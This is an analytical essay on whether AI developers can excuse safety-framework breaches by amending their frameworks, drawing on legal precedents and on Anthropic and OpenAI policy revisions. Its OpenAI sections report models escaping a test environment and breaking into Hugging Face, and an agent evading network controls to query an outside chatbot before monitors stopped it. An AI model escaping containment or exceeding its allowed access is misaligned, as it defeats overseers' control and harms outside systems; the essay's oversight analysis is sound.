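No court has ruled on whether amending a safety framework can cure an earlier breach, so a judge would probably look at how other fields handle similar problems. Companies have rewritten privacy policies after breaking them, and legislatures have repealed laws while cases under them were pending. The fictional developer's best precedent comes from repealed laws, but it applies only if a developer amending its framework is like a legislature repealing a statute.

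### A privacy policy rewritten after the breach

The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, made the following allegations in its complaint *In the Matter of Gateway Learning Corp* (2004). Gateway Learning sold "Hooked on Phonics" reading products to parents through its website. Its privacy policy promised not to sell, rent or lend customers' personal information without their explicit consent, and not to give anyone information about children under 13. But in April 2003 it began renting customers' details to marketers, including the age ranges and gender of their children. On 20 June it posted a new policy that allowed it to share names, addresses and phone numbers with "reputable companies". It continued renting out information collected under the old policy until about 1 July.

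The fictional developer also broke its own rule first, then adopted a new text that would have permitted what it had done.

The FTC alleged that Gateway's original promises were false, that applying the new policy to old information was unfair, and that Gateway deceived customers by failing to notify them of the change as its policy had promised. The first charge is the most relevant to whether a later amendment can cure a breach. Gateway began renting out customers' information at least seven weeks before the new policy, and the FTC did not accept that the policy excused those rentals. The third charge resembles the case of a developer that amends its framework without following its own amendment procedure.

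The second charge concerns a milder kind of retroactivity than the fictional developer needs. Gateway relied on its new policy to keep renting out information it had already collected, whereas the developer wants its new rule to cover a release that has already happened. If the FTC considered Gateway's approach unfair, it would hardly have been more lenient with the developer's.

Under the settlement the FTC announced, Gateway gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals and agreed not to share information collected under the old policy unless customers opted in. It also agreed not to apply future material changes retroactively without consent. Howard Beales, who directed the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said, "You can change the rules but not after the game has been played." Gateway could still use a new policy for new customers.

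Gateway's old policy included a section on how it might change, much as safety frameworks do. The law firm Wildman, Harrold, Allen & Dixon, in a comment reproduced on privacylawyer.ca (2005), concluded that reserving a right to change a policy doesn't give a company the right to apply the change to data it already holds. By the same reasoning, a developer that calls its framework a "living document" has warned readers about future versions, but it hasn't reserved a right to apply them to its earlier conduct.

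The comparison is limited because Gateway settled without admitting that it broke the law, so no judge tested the FTC's theory. Parents had also given their details under a specific promise, whereas most people who read a safety framework don't give the developer anything. The unfairness charge also required substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that other benefits didn't outweigh, and four missing days of testing may have injured nobody. But only the unfairness charge required injury, and SB 53 penalises a failure to follow a framework whether or not anyone is hurt.

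The FTC later addressed AI companies directly in *AI (and other) Companies* (2024), a blog post about companies that want to train models on their users' data. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Says Unilateral Policy Changes for AI Product Development Could Be Unfair* (2024) dates the post to 13 February 2024. The FTC warned that it may be unfair or deceptive for a company to loosen its data practices and tell consumers only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" (quoted in Security Boulevard's *FTC Warns AI Companies About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data* (2024)). The post cited Gateway as an earlier example.

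The blog post isn't binding, and it concerns data rather than safety testing. Its warning is also about amendments that are both secret and retroactive, so a developer could argue that announcing its amendment solves the problem. But the Gateway settlement required customers' consent as well as notice, which suggests that an announcement isn't enough. A company can ask its customers for consent to change a privacy promise, but a developer has no obvious way to ask the public to release it from a promise about catastrophic risk.

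### Waivers of a code of ethics

US public companies use Form 8-K to report certain events to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Item 5.05 of the SEC's *Form 8-K* covers changes to the code of ethics for a company's most senior executives, including its chief executive and chief financial officer. The company writes this code itself, as an AI developer writes its safety framework. The SEC's definition, reproduced in eCFR's *Code of ethics*, requires the code to be reasonably designed to deter wrongdoing and promote, among other things, "accountability for adherence to the code". A company without such a code must explain why.

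Item 5.05 requires a company to disclose any amendment to its code of ethics, or any waiver from it, within four business days. Technical, administrative or otherwise non-substantive amendments are exempt. The SEC defines a waiver as the company's approval of a "material departure" from the code. The company must describe the waiver, name the executive who received it and give its date.

If an executive officer learns of a material departure and the company doesn't act within a reasonable time, the SEC treats the inaction as an "implicit waiver", which the company must also disclose. The form doesn't define "reasonable time".

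Suppose a similar rule applied to safety frameworks, and an executive of the fictional developer learned of the four missing days on 8 March. If the company approved the short test after the fact, it would have to disclose a waiver. If it did nothing, it would eventually have to disclose an implicit waiver. It would also have to disclose its 15 March amendment by 19 March, but that disclosure would not necessarily cover the departure, because the duties to report amendments and waivers are separate. The company could argue that amending the rule counted as taking action. That reading seems strained, since changing the rule for the next release doesn't address the departure that already happened.

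SB 53 requires the developer to publish and justify the amendment, but not to announce the departure from the framework as a separate event. The EU Code comes closer to requiring this, because signatories must at least record their non-adherence.

Item 5.05 lets a company waive its own code for an executive, but such a waiver doesn't excuse the company from anything it owes to the state. SB 53 makes following the framework a legal duty of the developer. A developer that cited Item 5.05 to justify forgiving its own departures from the framework would therefore be trying to waive a duty it owes to the state.

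Item 5.05 is therefore more useful as a model for a disclosure rule than as an authority on liability. It may not produce many disclosures. Compliance Week's *Ethics Waivers Rare, Most Posted on Corporate Web Sites* reported that companies had disclosed relatively few waivers, usually on their own websites, as the rule allows. Executives may seldom depart from their codes, or companies may seldom conclude that a departure was material. A similar rule for frameworks would have the same weakness, because the developer would be the first to judge its own conduct.

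### When a legislature repeals the law

In 1969 police found three marijuana cigarettes at the home of Thomas Mann, a teacher in Rialto, California. He pleaded guilty to possession in 1971, and his school district asked a court to confirm that it could dismiss him. The district won at trial. While Mann's appeal was pending, the legislature passed a law that barred public bodies from penalising people for old possession convictions like his. The law took effect on 1 January 1977, and five days later the Supreme Court of California unanimously reversed the judgment in *Governing Board v. Mann*.

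The court applied a long-standing rule about claims that exist only because a statute created them, without deciding whether the district had been right under the old law. Under that rule, repealing the statute ends all pending cases unless someone has acquired a vested right or the legislature included a saving clause, which preserves claims that arose before the repeal. This applies even when a party has won at trial, as long as an appeal is unfinished.

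In *South Coast Regional Com. v. Gordon* (1978), the California Court of Appeal confirmed that the rule extends to civil penalties. It also recognised an exception where the legislature repeals a statute and at the same time re-enacts it in substantially the same form.

This is the fictional developer's best precedent. A penalty under SB 53 exists only because of a statute, and six days of testing was unlawful only because of the ten-day rule. The developer has now removed that rule and included no clause preserving liability under the old version. On this argument, the Attorney General's claim should fail, as the school district's did.

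The argument leaves out the fact that the legislature, not Mann, repealed the law he had been accused under. The court explained that people who pursue a statutory remedy know the legislature may abolish it at any time, which makes sense because the legislature created the remedy. The fictional developer, by contrast, wrote the ten-day rule but did not create the penalty for breaking it.

In *United States v. Hark* (1943), a criminal case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts gave a related explanation, tracing the traditional rule to a presumption that a legislature repealing an offence means to pardon past offenders. A legislature can sensibly grant such a pardon after deciding that the conduct no longer deserves punishment, but a developer that amends its framework would be pardoning itself.

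The argument also rests on a confusion between the framework and the statute. SB 53 would still be in force after 15 March and would still require developers to comply with their frameworks. A better comparison is a government withdrawing a detailed rule but keeping the law that makes it an offence to break such rules.

In *United States v. Hark* (1944), the U.S. Supreme Court held that revoking a price regulation did not prevent prosecution for a violation committed while it was in force. The defendants were accused of violating a wartime regulation that took effect in July 1942. On 16 December, the government replaced it with a revised version, revoking the relevant sections. A grand jury's indictment reached the court five days later. The trial judge dismissed the indictment, and the Supreme Court reversed his decision.

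In *United States v. Philipp*, a later case involving wartime restrictions on toys and games, the court explained the reasoning. Amending or revoking a regulation doesn't repeal the Act that authorized it, and the government can still prosecute earlier violations while the Act remains in force. If we treat the framework as the regulation and SB 53 as the Act, the 1 March release remains a violation.

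Hark doesn't bind a California court interpreting a California statute, and a framework isn't a government regulation. But these differences mostly hurt the developer. The defendants in Hark could at least argue that the government itself had abandoned the rule, whereas in the fictional case only the accused company has abandoned it.

Giving a developer a legislature's power of repeal would also have strange results. Because Mann applies until an appeal is over, the developer could lose at trial, delete the rule it had broken and then win on appeal. It would have no reason to amend until a case against it looked likely to succeed.

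Developers could remove any remaining doubt by adding a saving clause to their frameworks. eCFR's *Effect of termination or amendment* reproduces one from a federal regulation, under which an amendment does not "release or extinguish any violation" unless the responsible official provides otherwise. An honest developer would lose very little by including a similar clause. Even without one, an amendment wouldn't cure a breach, because the liability comes from SB 53.

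Mann would be a strong argument for the developer if California itself repealed SB 53. Suppose the Attorney General sued the fictional developer in 2027, and in 2028 the legislature abolished the penalty without a saving clause and without enacting a similar one. The developer might then escape the penalty, even if it had never amended its framework. Lawmakers who want to replace SB 53 without forgiving earlier breaches should therefore include a saving clause.

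### Pollution that has stopped

A developer that reads SB 53's "fails to comply" as excluding past breaches would find its best support in environmental law.

Gwaltney of Smithfield ran a meat-packing plant on the Pagan River in Virginia under a permit that limited its discharges. Between 1981 and 1984 it exceeded its limits for one form of nitrogen 87 times, chlorine 34 times and faecal bacteria 31 times. New equipment ended the violations, and the last reported one was in May 1984. Two environmental groups sued the following month.

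The Clean Water Act allows citizens to sue anyone "alleged to be in violation" of a permit. In *Gwaltney of Smithfield, Ltd. v. Chesapeake Bay Foundation, Inc.* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this wording doesn't cover violations that are wholly in the past. Citizens must allege in good faith that the violations are continuing or likely to recur. The Court sent the case back to decide whether the plaintiffs had done so.

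Besides the grammar, the Court relied on the Act's notice requirement. Citizens have to notify a polluter before suing, so that it has a chance to comply and make the suit unnecessary. The notice would be pointless if citizens could sue over violations that had already ended. The Court also regarded citizen suits as a supplement to government enforcement, not a replacement for it. A separate provision of the Act covers civil penalties sought by the government, and it doesn't use the words "to be in violation".

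So the decision limits who can sue over past violations but doesn't make those violations lawful. Under SB 53, only the Attorney General can seek the penalty, which puts him in the government enforcer's position. The wording also differs, because being "in violation" describes a continuing state, while a company can "fail" to do something on a single day.

Gwaltney bought equipment that reduced its pollution, whereas the fictional developer only changed the wording of its framework. Gwaltney couldn't raise its own chlorine limit because Virginia's water board had issued the permit. The developer's equivalent of the new equipment would be to complete the four missing days of testing. If a real repair leaves a company open to government penalties for past violations, a change of wording should not protect it any better.

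Gwaltney would matter more if legislators let private citizens enforce safety frameworks. If they copied the Clean Water Act's wording and its notice requirement, a citizen would have to warn the developer before suing, and the developer could amend its framework during the notice period. The breach might then be wholly past by the time the suit began, even though the model was no safer. A notice period works well for a factory because the quickest way to comply is usually to stop polluting, but a company that writes its own rules may find it quicker to edit them.

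### Later precautions as evidence

A developer may worry that any amendment will look like an admission of a breach. Section 1151 of California's Evidence Code, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Evidence Code*, addresses a similar worry. If someone takes a precaution after an event, and the precaution would have made the event less likely, nobody can use it as evidence of "negligence or culpable conduct". The drafters feared that people would otherwise put off repairs.

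Courts can also exclude evidence of precautions other than physical repairs. In *McIntyre v. Colonies-Pacific, LLC* (2014), the California Court of Appeal upheld the exclusion of evidence that a shopping centre had hired a security guard after an armed robbery at a jewellery shop, according to the legal alert *Evidence of Shopping Center’s Hiring of Security Service Excluded* (2014). The same rule could plausibly cover a new safety procedure at an AI company.

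Suppose the fictional developer had tightened its framework on 15 March by keeping the ten-day rule and requiring someone to check the testing schedule before every release. That check would have made the short test less likely, so it fits section 1151 well. Raising the requirement from ten days to fifteen would fit less well, because a team that overlooked one number could have overlooked the other. The increase would fit better if the event in question were a cyberattack that longer testing might have prevented.

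Even an amendment that tightens a framework might be admissible as evidence against the developer in a case under SB 53. In *Ault v. International Harvester Co* (1974), the plaintiff blamed a vehicle accident on a defective aluminium gear box, and the jury heard that the manufacturer had switched to iron three years after the accident. The Supreme Court of California allowed this evidence because the plaintiff was relying on strict liability, which doesn't require proof of fault. SB 53's duty to follow a framework also seems to apply without proof of fault, so a court could extend the same reasoning to it.

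The court in Ault also doubted that a mass producer would refuse to improve a product, and risk more lawsuits and bad publicity, merely to keep evidence out of one trial. That seems less certain for a safety framework. A developer that leaves a weak framework alone may face no further lawsuits, since it breaks no promise by failing to make a stronger one. So there is a reasonable policy case for not using a tightening amendment as evidence against a developer, even if section 1151 doesn't strictly apply. The Attorney General would rarely need that evidence, because the old framework and the testing schedule are enough to prove the departure.

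The actual amendment of 15 March loosened the framework, and section 1151 fits it poorly. Requiring testing only "of suitable length" would not have made the six-day test less likely. The developer could argue that the relevant event was the breach, which would not have occurred under the looser rule. But lowering a standard is neither a precaution nor the kind of repair the drafters wanted to encourage.

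Section 1151 is also narrow. *Subsequent remedial measures* (Schwartz, 2017) explains that lawyers can introduce later precautions for other purposes, such as contradicting a witness or showing that a defendant acknowledged a duty. If the fictional developer testified that its framework had never really required ten days, the Attorney General could contradict that testimony by showing that the developer later deleted the number.

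That evidence would help his case but not settle it. Justice Clark, dissenting in Ault, pointed out that manufacturers change products for many reasons, including cost and appearance, and that a jury may read too much into a single change. Developers likewise revise frameworks to simplify them or reflect new research. A court would learn more from internal messages about why the developer amended its framework than from the fact that it did.

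### Rules that a company writes for itself

The Gateway case and Item 5.05 are the closest analogies to safety frameworks, because in both the company wrote the text and could rewrite it. The FTC and the SEC each accepted that companies would revise their documents, but neither treated a revision as curing an earlier departure. Gateway is more useful for deciding liability, even though it was only a settlement, because the FTC charged a company that had broken its promise and then changed it.

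Although nobody made the developer promise ten days, SB 53 now requires it to keep to the number it chose for as long as that number stands. The developer might object that it should be freer to withdraw a rule it wrote voluntarily. That was a fair point when frameworks were purely voluntary, and it still is for future releases.

Mann and Gwaltney need more adjustment, because in both cases someone other than the accused party controlled the rule. Mann benefited from a decision by elected legislators. Gwaltney couldn't change its permit, so it had to change its plant. A court that applied either decision to a developer without accounting for this difference would let the developer excuse its own breach by changing the rule, which neither Mann nor Gwaltney could do. Hark is safer to apply, because the Supreme Court refused to let a revised rule excuse earlier conduct even though the government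 had revised it.

Section 1151 is relevant by analogy, mainly as a reason for restraint. An Attorney General deciding how large a penalty to seek could choose not to count a stricter framework against the developer that adopted it, but need not treat a developer that deleted its only measurable rule the same way.

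## Revisions made near a release or after an incident

No real developer is known to have broken a definite rule and then deleted it two weeks later, as the fictional one did. The closest cases are revisions that Anthropic made shortly before a release or before a demanding rule took effect, and one that OpenAI announced while dealing with a security incident and preparing a model with Critical cyber capability. These revisions mostly concern voluntary documents, so no SB 53 penalty depended on them, but they show how developers explain such changes and how much an outsider can find out afterwards.

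### Anthropic and Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, with stricter levels for more dangerous models. Anthropic defined only ASL-2 and ASL-3, but wrote that it would "commit to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". Before it trained an ASL-3 model, it was supposed to set the capability thresholds for ASL-4 and the "warning sign evaluations" that would show a model was approaching them. The company would then know what ASL-4 required before its models came close to that level.

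On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections. The same day, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the policy then in force, version 2.2 of 14 May, didn't define ASL-4. The article accused Anthropic of releasing the model without meeting requirements it had "previously promised".

A spokesperson replied that the 2023 text was "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision, after which the levels referred to increasingly strict sets of safeguards and Anthropic no longer had to define the next one in advance. If that account is right, Anthropic had dropped the promise seven months before the release, not eight days before. Leaving ASL-4 undefined therefore broke no rule in force on 22 May. It could have broken the 2023 text only if Anthropic had started training an ASL-3 model before October 2024,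 which Obsolete did not allege.

Anthropic also told the outlet that its current policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. The outlet added this to the article but objected that the thresholds were high-level and came without the warning sign evaluations.

The complaint about disclosure is stronger. Anthropic's website lists the major changes in each version, but the list did not explicitly mention that the ASL-4 promise had ended. Anthropic had linked a redline (a copy that marks the differences between two versions) from the same page, and the redline did discuss the change. Obsolete added this to its article after publication. A reader commenting on the article also pointed to an entry in the policy's own change log, and explained that Anthropic had replaced the promise with one to revisit its thresholds on reaching a new level.

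"Quietly" is only partly fair, because anyone who read the redline could find the change, but the summary that most people would read did not mention one of the company's earliest promises. A reviewer can't rely on a developer's list of changes, even when the developer has published a complete comparison next to it.

Anthropic changed the ASL-3 security requirement in version 2.2, eight days before releasing Opus 4 under ASL-3. The requirement is meant to prevent theft of a model's weights, but the new version excluded theft by sophisticated insiders, broadly employees with access to the systems that process the weights.

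This resembles the version of the fictional case in which the developer amends its rule on 26 February and releases the model on 1 March. If Anthropic's security fell short of the old standard but met the new one, the release complied because the amendment came first, and there was no breach to cure at release. A critic could still reasonably object that the company lowered the standard just before it had to meet it. The release date may not be the only one that counts, because a security rule can apply to weights on a company's own servers. A reviewer would therefore also want to know whether ASL-3 security was already due before 14 May. This is difficult to answer because Anthropic adopted the protections as a precaution, without having determined that Opus 4 needed them.

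When Obsolete asked what a commitment was worth if the company could change it at any time, the spokesperson disagreed with the premise and pointed to the policy's amendment procedure, which requires board approval. That procedure addresses the suggestion that one executive could rewrite the policy on a whim, but it doesn't explain why a change had to come just before a release.

### The end of Anthropic's pause commitment

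Before February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless it had measures in place to keep the risks acceptable. GovAI compared the old and new texts and explained that this language implied Anthropic would pause if it couldn't keep the risks acceptable. Version 3.0, published on 24 February, removed the language.

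Anthropic replaced the old structure with two lists. The first contains safeguards it will maintain whatever its competitors do, including its existing ASL-3 protections. The second contains stronger safeguards that it recommends for the whole industry and will only "strive to advance". Anthropic moved one of its former commitments, security good enough to keep a hostile state from stealing the weights, to the second list.

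The rule on automated AI research also changed. The old policy, as GovAI describes it, set the threshold at a model that could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely. Once a model reached it, Anthropic had to produce an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. The new threshold is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Anthropic no longer commits to producing an affirmative case, though it recommends that developers make a "strong argument" about the risks when a model reaches the new threshold.

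Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for restructuring the policy:

- Tests often can't establish whether a model has crossed a threshold. In biology, Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can't argue that the risk is low. But it can't show that the risk is high either, because laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.
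- Governments had moved slowly on AI safety, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
- One company may be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND described its strictest standard for protecting weights as "currently not possible".

GovAI adds a reason from the policy itself: the old rules discouraged honesty. Declaring that a model had reached a threshold would trigger burdensome safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. That is a real defect, and amending the rules is a sensible way to fix it. But every burdensome safeguard creates some incentive to deny that it is due, so this reason can't justify removing all of them.

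Anthropic could also have kept the higher levels and defined them loosely enough to make compliance easy. It wrote that it rejected this option because it would undermine the spirit of the policy, and that it chose instead to restructure the policy "before we reach these higher levels".

On that account, Anthropic changed the rule before it applied, and no departure is known to have existed on 24 February. GovAI found that the company had not lowered any existing safeguard. The old research threshold is the most obvious place to look for a departure, because Anthropic acknowledged that its models had in some cases "clearly approached" thresholds and that it did not know whether they had passed them. It said it had applied the relevant safeguards in those cases. If a model had already reached the research threshold and Anthropic had produced no affirmative case, Anthropic would have breached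 the framework before version 3.0, and the new text would not have erased that breach. Neither GovAI nor Anthropic has reported such a breach.

Many people felt betrayed anyway. GovAI reports that they had understood the pause commitment as binding, and that Anthropic had failed to correct them. But the commitment had always had an exception. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended the exception to cases where any developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

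A reviewer deciding whether Anthropic had broken its policy would have to apply that exception. But the exception is a poor answer to people who trusted the policy, because Anthropic put it in a footnote and publicly described the policy as a commitment. Before version 3.0, Anthropic started with strict future safeguards and could relax them if competitors did less. Under version 3.0, it starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead.

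GovAI's researchers disliked the update at first but came to see it more favourably. They reasoned that Anthropic could keep its promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception, or drop it openly and publish more about its risks. They preferred openness to a promise the company would not keep. The argument is good but depends on a prediction that Anthropic would not have paused, which the amendment made impossible to test. The researchers also worried that competitors would copy the weaker commitments without the new transparency measures, which include a report on overall risk every three to six months.

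Anthropic disclosed this revision far more fully than the one in the Opus 4 dispute. It published the new policy with a long explanation, a roadmap of safety goals and its first risk report. The word "pause" does not appear in the announcement, but in a separate post quoted by GovAI, Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, called the move away from implied pause commitments "the biggest change". People who read only the announcement would have learned that Anthropic was adopting "more realistic" commitments, but might not have realised which commitment it had given up.

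Anthropic did not explain some changes. GovAI found that version 3.0 had removed radiological and nuclear risks and a reference to cyber operations, which the old policy had listed as a capability under "active assessment". GovAI guessed that Anthropic had come to think these risks were unlikely to be catastrophic. By August, Anthropic had found evidence that its own models had broken into real systems during evaluations, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Anthropic's separate legal framework covers cyberattacks, so the removal did not affect what California can enforce.

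Anthropic's July 2026 policy was its ninth version and, counting from the versions GovAI lists, the fourth after 3.0 in about five months. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August the company argued it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Under the old policy, outsiders could have judged that argument against a promise to pause. Now they can assess the argument's quality, but a weak argument would not break the promise.

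### OpenAI and Astra

OpenAI's sequence is different because the company announced that it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework, then classified a model as Critical and released it before any new version was known to have appeared. OpenAI described the main steps in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and the *Path to Astra* post. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported the later incident in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026).

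| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's models escape a test environment and break into Hugging Face |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it can't rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and pauses Astra work that lacks stricter security |
| 18 August | OpenAI discloses a two-week pause in some training, keeps its largest planned run on hold and announces changes to the framework |
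| 28 August | OpenAI restarts a large training run that it had paused |
| 1 September | OpenAI designates Astra as Critical and judges its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases Astra |
| 20 September – 1 October | OpenAI stops training and evaluating its most capable models after an agent gets past network controls |
| 18 November | OpenAI publishes an account of how it manages risk from training to deployment |

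OpenAI said it rewrote the framework because models were reaching capabilities it had only imagined when it wrote most of the document in 2023. The company stressed to Axios that its new safety measures were not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face breach. They were clearly a reaction in part, because OpenAI named the breach and the evidence about Astra as the two developments that made the work more urgent.

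Revising safety rules after an incident is not suspicious, particularly when the company also changes what it does. The model mainly responsible for the breach was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to 日本時事新聞. OpenAI had not been monitoring it because the company had underestimated what it could do, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki told reporters (Constantin). By 18 August, OpenAI required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that used tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. It estimated that this added roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

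Unlike the fictional developer, which amended its framework without changing its testing, OpenAI changed its practices without amending its framework. OpenAI's approach is better for safety, but it means outsiders have to assess a new practice against an old rule.

### The rule on halting development

The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a model with Critical cyber capability until it has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI did not stop all work on Astra after 7 August. On 18 August, it wrote that some Astra training and evaluations met its new requirements, while "a significant number" of workloads remained paused. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to "slow down" development until it had the right safeguards, and that the framework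 required this, but at Critical the framework requires a halt.

OpenAI can argue that the duty to halt had not yet begun. On 7 August it had only failed to rule out Critical capability, and it designated Astra Critical 25 days later. OpenAI's framework treats a model "forecasted" to reach Critical as dangerous, but it requires additional safeguards during development for such a model. OpenAI applied stricter security and monitored Astra's work as an agent, which fits that requirement well.

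Astra's abilities didn't depend on when OpenAI recognised them, and this argument gives a developer a reason to investigate slowly, because it may keep training until it is certain. OpenAI doesn't seem to have done this, since it announced its suspicion the day after reaching it and settled the matter in under four weeks. But another developer could use the same argument to delay a halt for months.

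OpenAI's other defence is that it specified the safeguards before it resumed the riskiest work. The rule doesn't require OpenAI to publish those safeguards or add them to the framework. By 18 August it had "defined and started implementing" stronger security requirements. It restarted the large run on 28 August and says new safety and security requirements were in place by then. If those requirements amounted to a Critical standard, the duty to halt may already have ended.

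This is hard for an outsider to check. The framework's appendices describe the kinds of safeguards and evidence OpenAI uses for High models. The nearest equivalent for Critical is in the *Path to Astra* post, where OpenAI wrote that safeguards must robustly prevent malicious users from developing certain attacks, and must rapidly detect and contain a misaligned model's harmful actions. These are goals more than specifications, and OpenAI published them four days after restarting the run.

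A standard written in advance would also have made the release easier to judge. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with prohibited cyber tasks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had other layers of protection against the attempts that Astra didn't refuse. But the framework sets no minimum refusal rate for a Critical model, so readers can't use it to judge whether 91.5% is good enough.

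In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected "to further update" the document before any of its models reached Critical. It is not known to have done so. When it made the designation on 1 September, it linked the words "Preparedness Framework" to its announcement of the April 2025 version (OpenAI).

An expectation is weaker than a promise, so missing it was probably not a departure from the framework. It still mattered, because OpenAI had planned to fill in its placeholder rule for Critical before it had a model at that level. Instead, the company had to work out the details when it already had such a model and a release was approaching, which is when the temptation to choose a convenient standard is greatest.

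The August record doesn't clearly establish either a breach of the halting rule or compliance with it, because it doesn't show when OpenAI settled on its Critical standard or which Astra training runs continued before then. The legal stakes are limited either way, since OpenAI had made the Governance Framework its SB 53 document in May.

### The rewritten framework

OpenAI is not known to have published a rewritten Preparedness Framework by early December 2026, more than three months after announcing the rewrite. On 28 September, it proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

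OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, covers much of what a new framework would need. According to 日本時事新聞's summary, it divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. It may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence for safety falls short.

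That last point overlaps with the old halting rule in the Preparedness Framework, which requires a halt at a defined capability until OpenAI has specified certain standards. But the November document, as summarised, leaves more to the company's judgement of the evidence. OpenAI is not known to have withdrawn the old rule, so it is safest to assume that both texts apply and that the stricter one still governs the next Critical model.

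Putting new rules in blog posts makes it harder to tell when a developer has departed from them. In August, OpenAI wrote that if its teams couldn't dismiss a highest-priority alert within 30 minutes, they were expected to pause the activity. In the September incident, an agent in training used a weakness in the network's naming system to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop the work (日本時事新聞).

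That looks like a missed deadline, unless the alert had a lower priority or the reviewers first took it for a false alarm. Even if OpenAI missed the deadline, it is unclear whether it departed from any framework, because the 30-minute rule appeared in a post about current practice. OpenAI could also change the time limit without amending a framework, by describing a different practice in its next post.

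The delay has one advantage for OpenAI, which is that it could not have relied on a new text to justify how it developed or released Astra, because none existed in September. If the rewritten framework eventually permits development at Critical under strict controls, it will describe roughly what OpenAI did in August. Readers should still judge the August work against the April 2025 text, rather than conclude from the new one that the work had always been allowed.

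### Timing and motive

A revision made days before a release looks like an attempt to allow the release, and sometimes it may be, but the two can also coincide for innocent reasons. OpenAI and Anthropic both left parts of their rules to be completed later. It is sensible to finish those parts when a model that will trigger them is approaching, although that is also when the company has most to gain from lenient rules.

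Releases are also so frequent that a revision can fall near one by chance. OpenAI released or previewed major models in June, July and September 2026, so almost any revision that summer would have fallen within about a month of one. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy came eight days before Opus 4, and that timing is more suspicious because the revision changed a standard that Anthropic was about to apply for the first time, to that model. A change to its whistleblowing procedure that week would have been much less suspicious because it would have had no such link to the model.

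The timing of a revision after an incident does not show whether it was justified. Soon after a breach, a company may tighten its rules, as most people would want, or loosen them, possibly to excuse itself. Delaying a revision can look bad too. If OpenAI publishes its new framework while California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack is pending, critics may call it a legal manoeuvre, even though the company announced the rewrite three months before the state sued.

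OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, a day before it released its o3 model. The new version split up a category called Model Autonomy. AI self-improvement remained a "Tracked Category", with thresholds and required safeguards, while long-range autonomy became a "Research Category", which had neither. OpenAI disclosed the change prominently and explained that it did not yet understand the risk well enough to make it a Tracked Category.

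The change seems to have had little to do with o3. It mattered ten months later, in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, when OpenAI's defence relied on a capability that still had no threshold. There is no evidence that OpenAI planned this in 2025, and its explanation was reasonable. But a reviewer who checked only for revisions in the weeks before GPT-5.3-Codex's release would have missed the one that most affected the dispute.

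## Separating honest revision from evasion

Six questions can help distinguish an honest amendment from an evasive one, since the timing of a revision is a poor guide to its purpose. Some come from the law, and others reflect how a responsible company ought to behave.

### What to ask about an amendment

A reviewer should check above all whether the developer applies the amendment to past conduct, which none of the three regimes expressly allows. The reviewer should look both in the amendment and in the developer's statements to journalists and regulators.

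A reviewer should then find out whether the developer knew about the departure when it amended the framework. A developer that didn't know can't have been trying to excuse the departure, whereas one that knew had a motive to write a rule that the release would have satisfied. Knowing doesn't prove bad faith, because people often discover that a rule is faulty by breaking it, and in a large company the people who approve amendments may be among the last to hear about a missed test.

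It matters whether the developer followed its own amendment procedure, because a good procedure involves people with no stake in the release and records what they knew. But a board can follow the procedure properly and still approve an evasive amendment.

The most revealing question is whether the developer's reason for the amendment would still hold if there had been no departure. "Testers rarely find anything after the sixth day" would be just as true if the fictional developer had tested for the full ten days. "We are bringing the text into line with our practice" fails because the practice is the departure. This is also the hardest question for outsiders to answer, and the best evidence is anything that predates the breach, such as old drafts, test results or complaints from the testers.

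It is usually easier to see whether an amendment loosens or tightens the framework, but some do both, for example by shortening the tests and doubling the number of testers. In those cases, a reviewer can ask whether the earlier release would have complied with the new text. If the new text is vague, any release would usually comply, which is a reason to distrust the text.

Finally, a reviewer should check whether the developer admits the breach in its published justification. Readers who don't know that it has just broken a rule have no reason to ask the other questions.

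The law supports some of these questions better than others.

| Question | California and New York | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Does the developer apply the amendment to past conduct? | No express rule, but the duty to comply implies that it can't | No express rule, but the duty to record past non-adherence implies that it can't |
| Did it already know of the departure? | Relevant to the good-faith exception for misleading statements, and perhaps to the penalty | No express rule |
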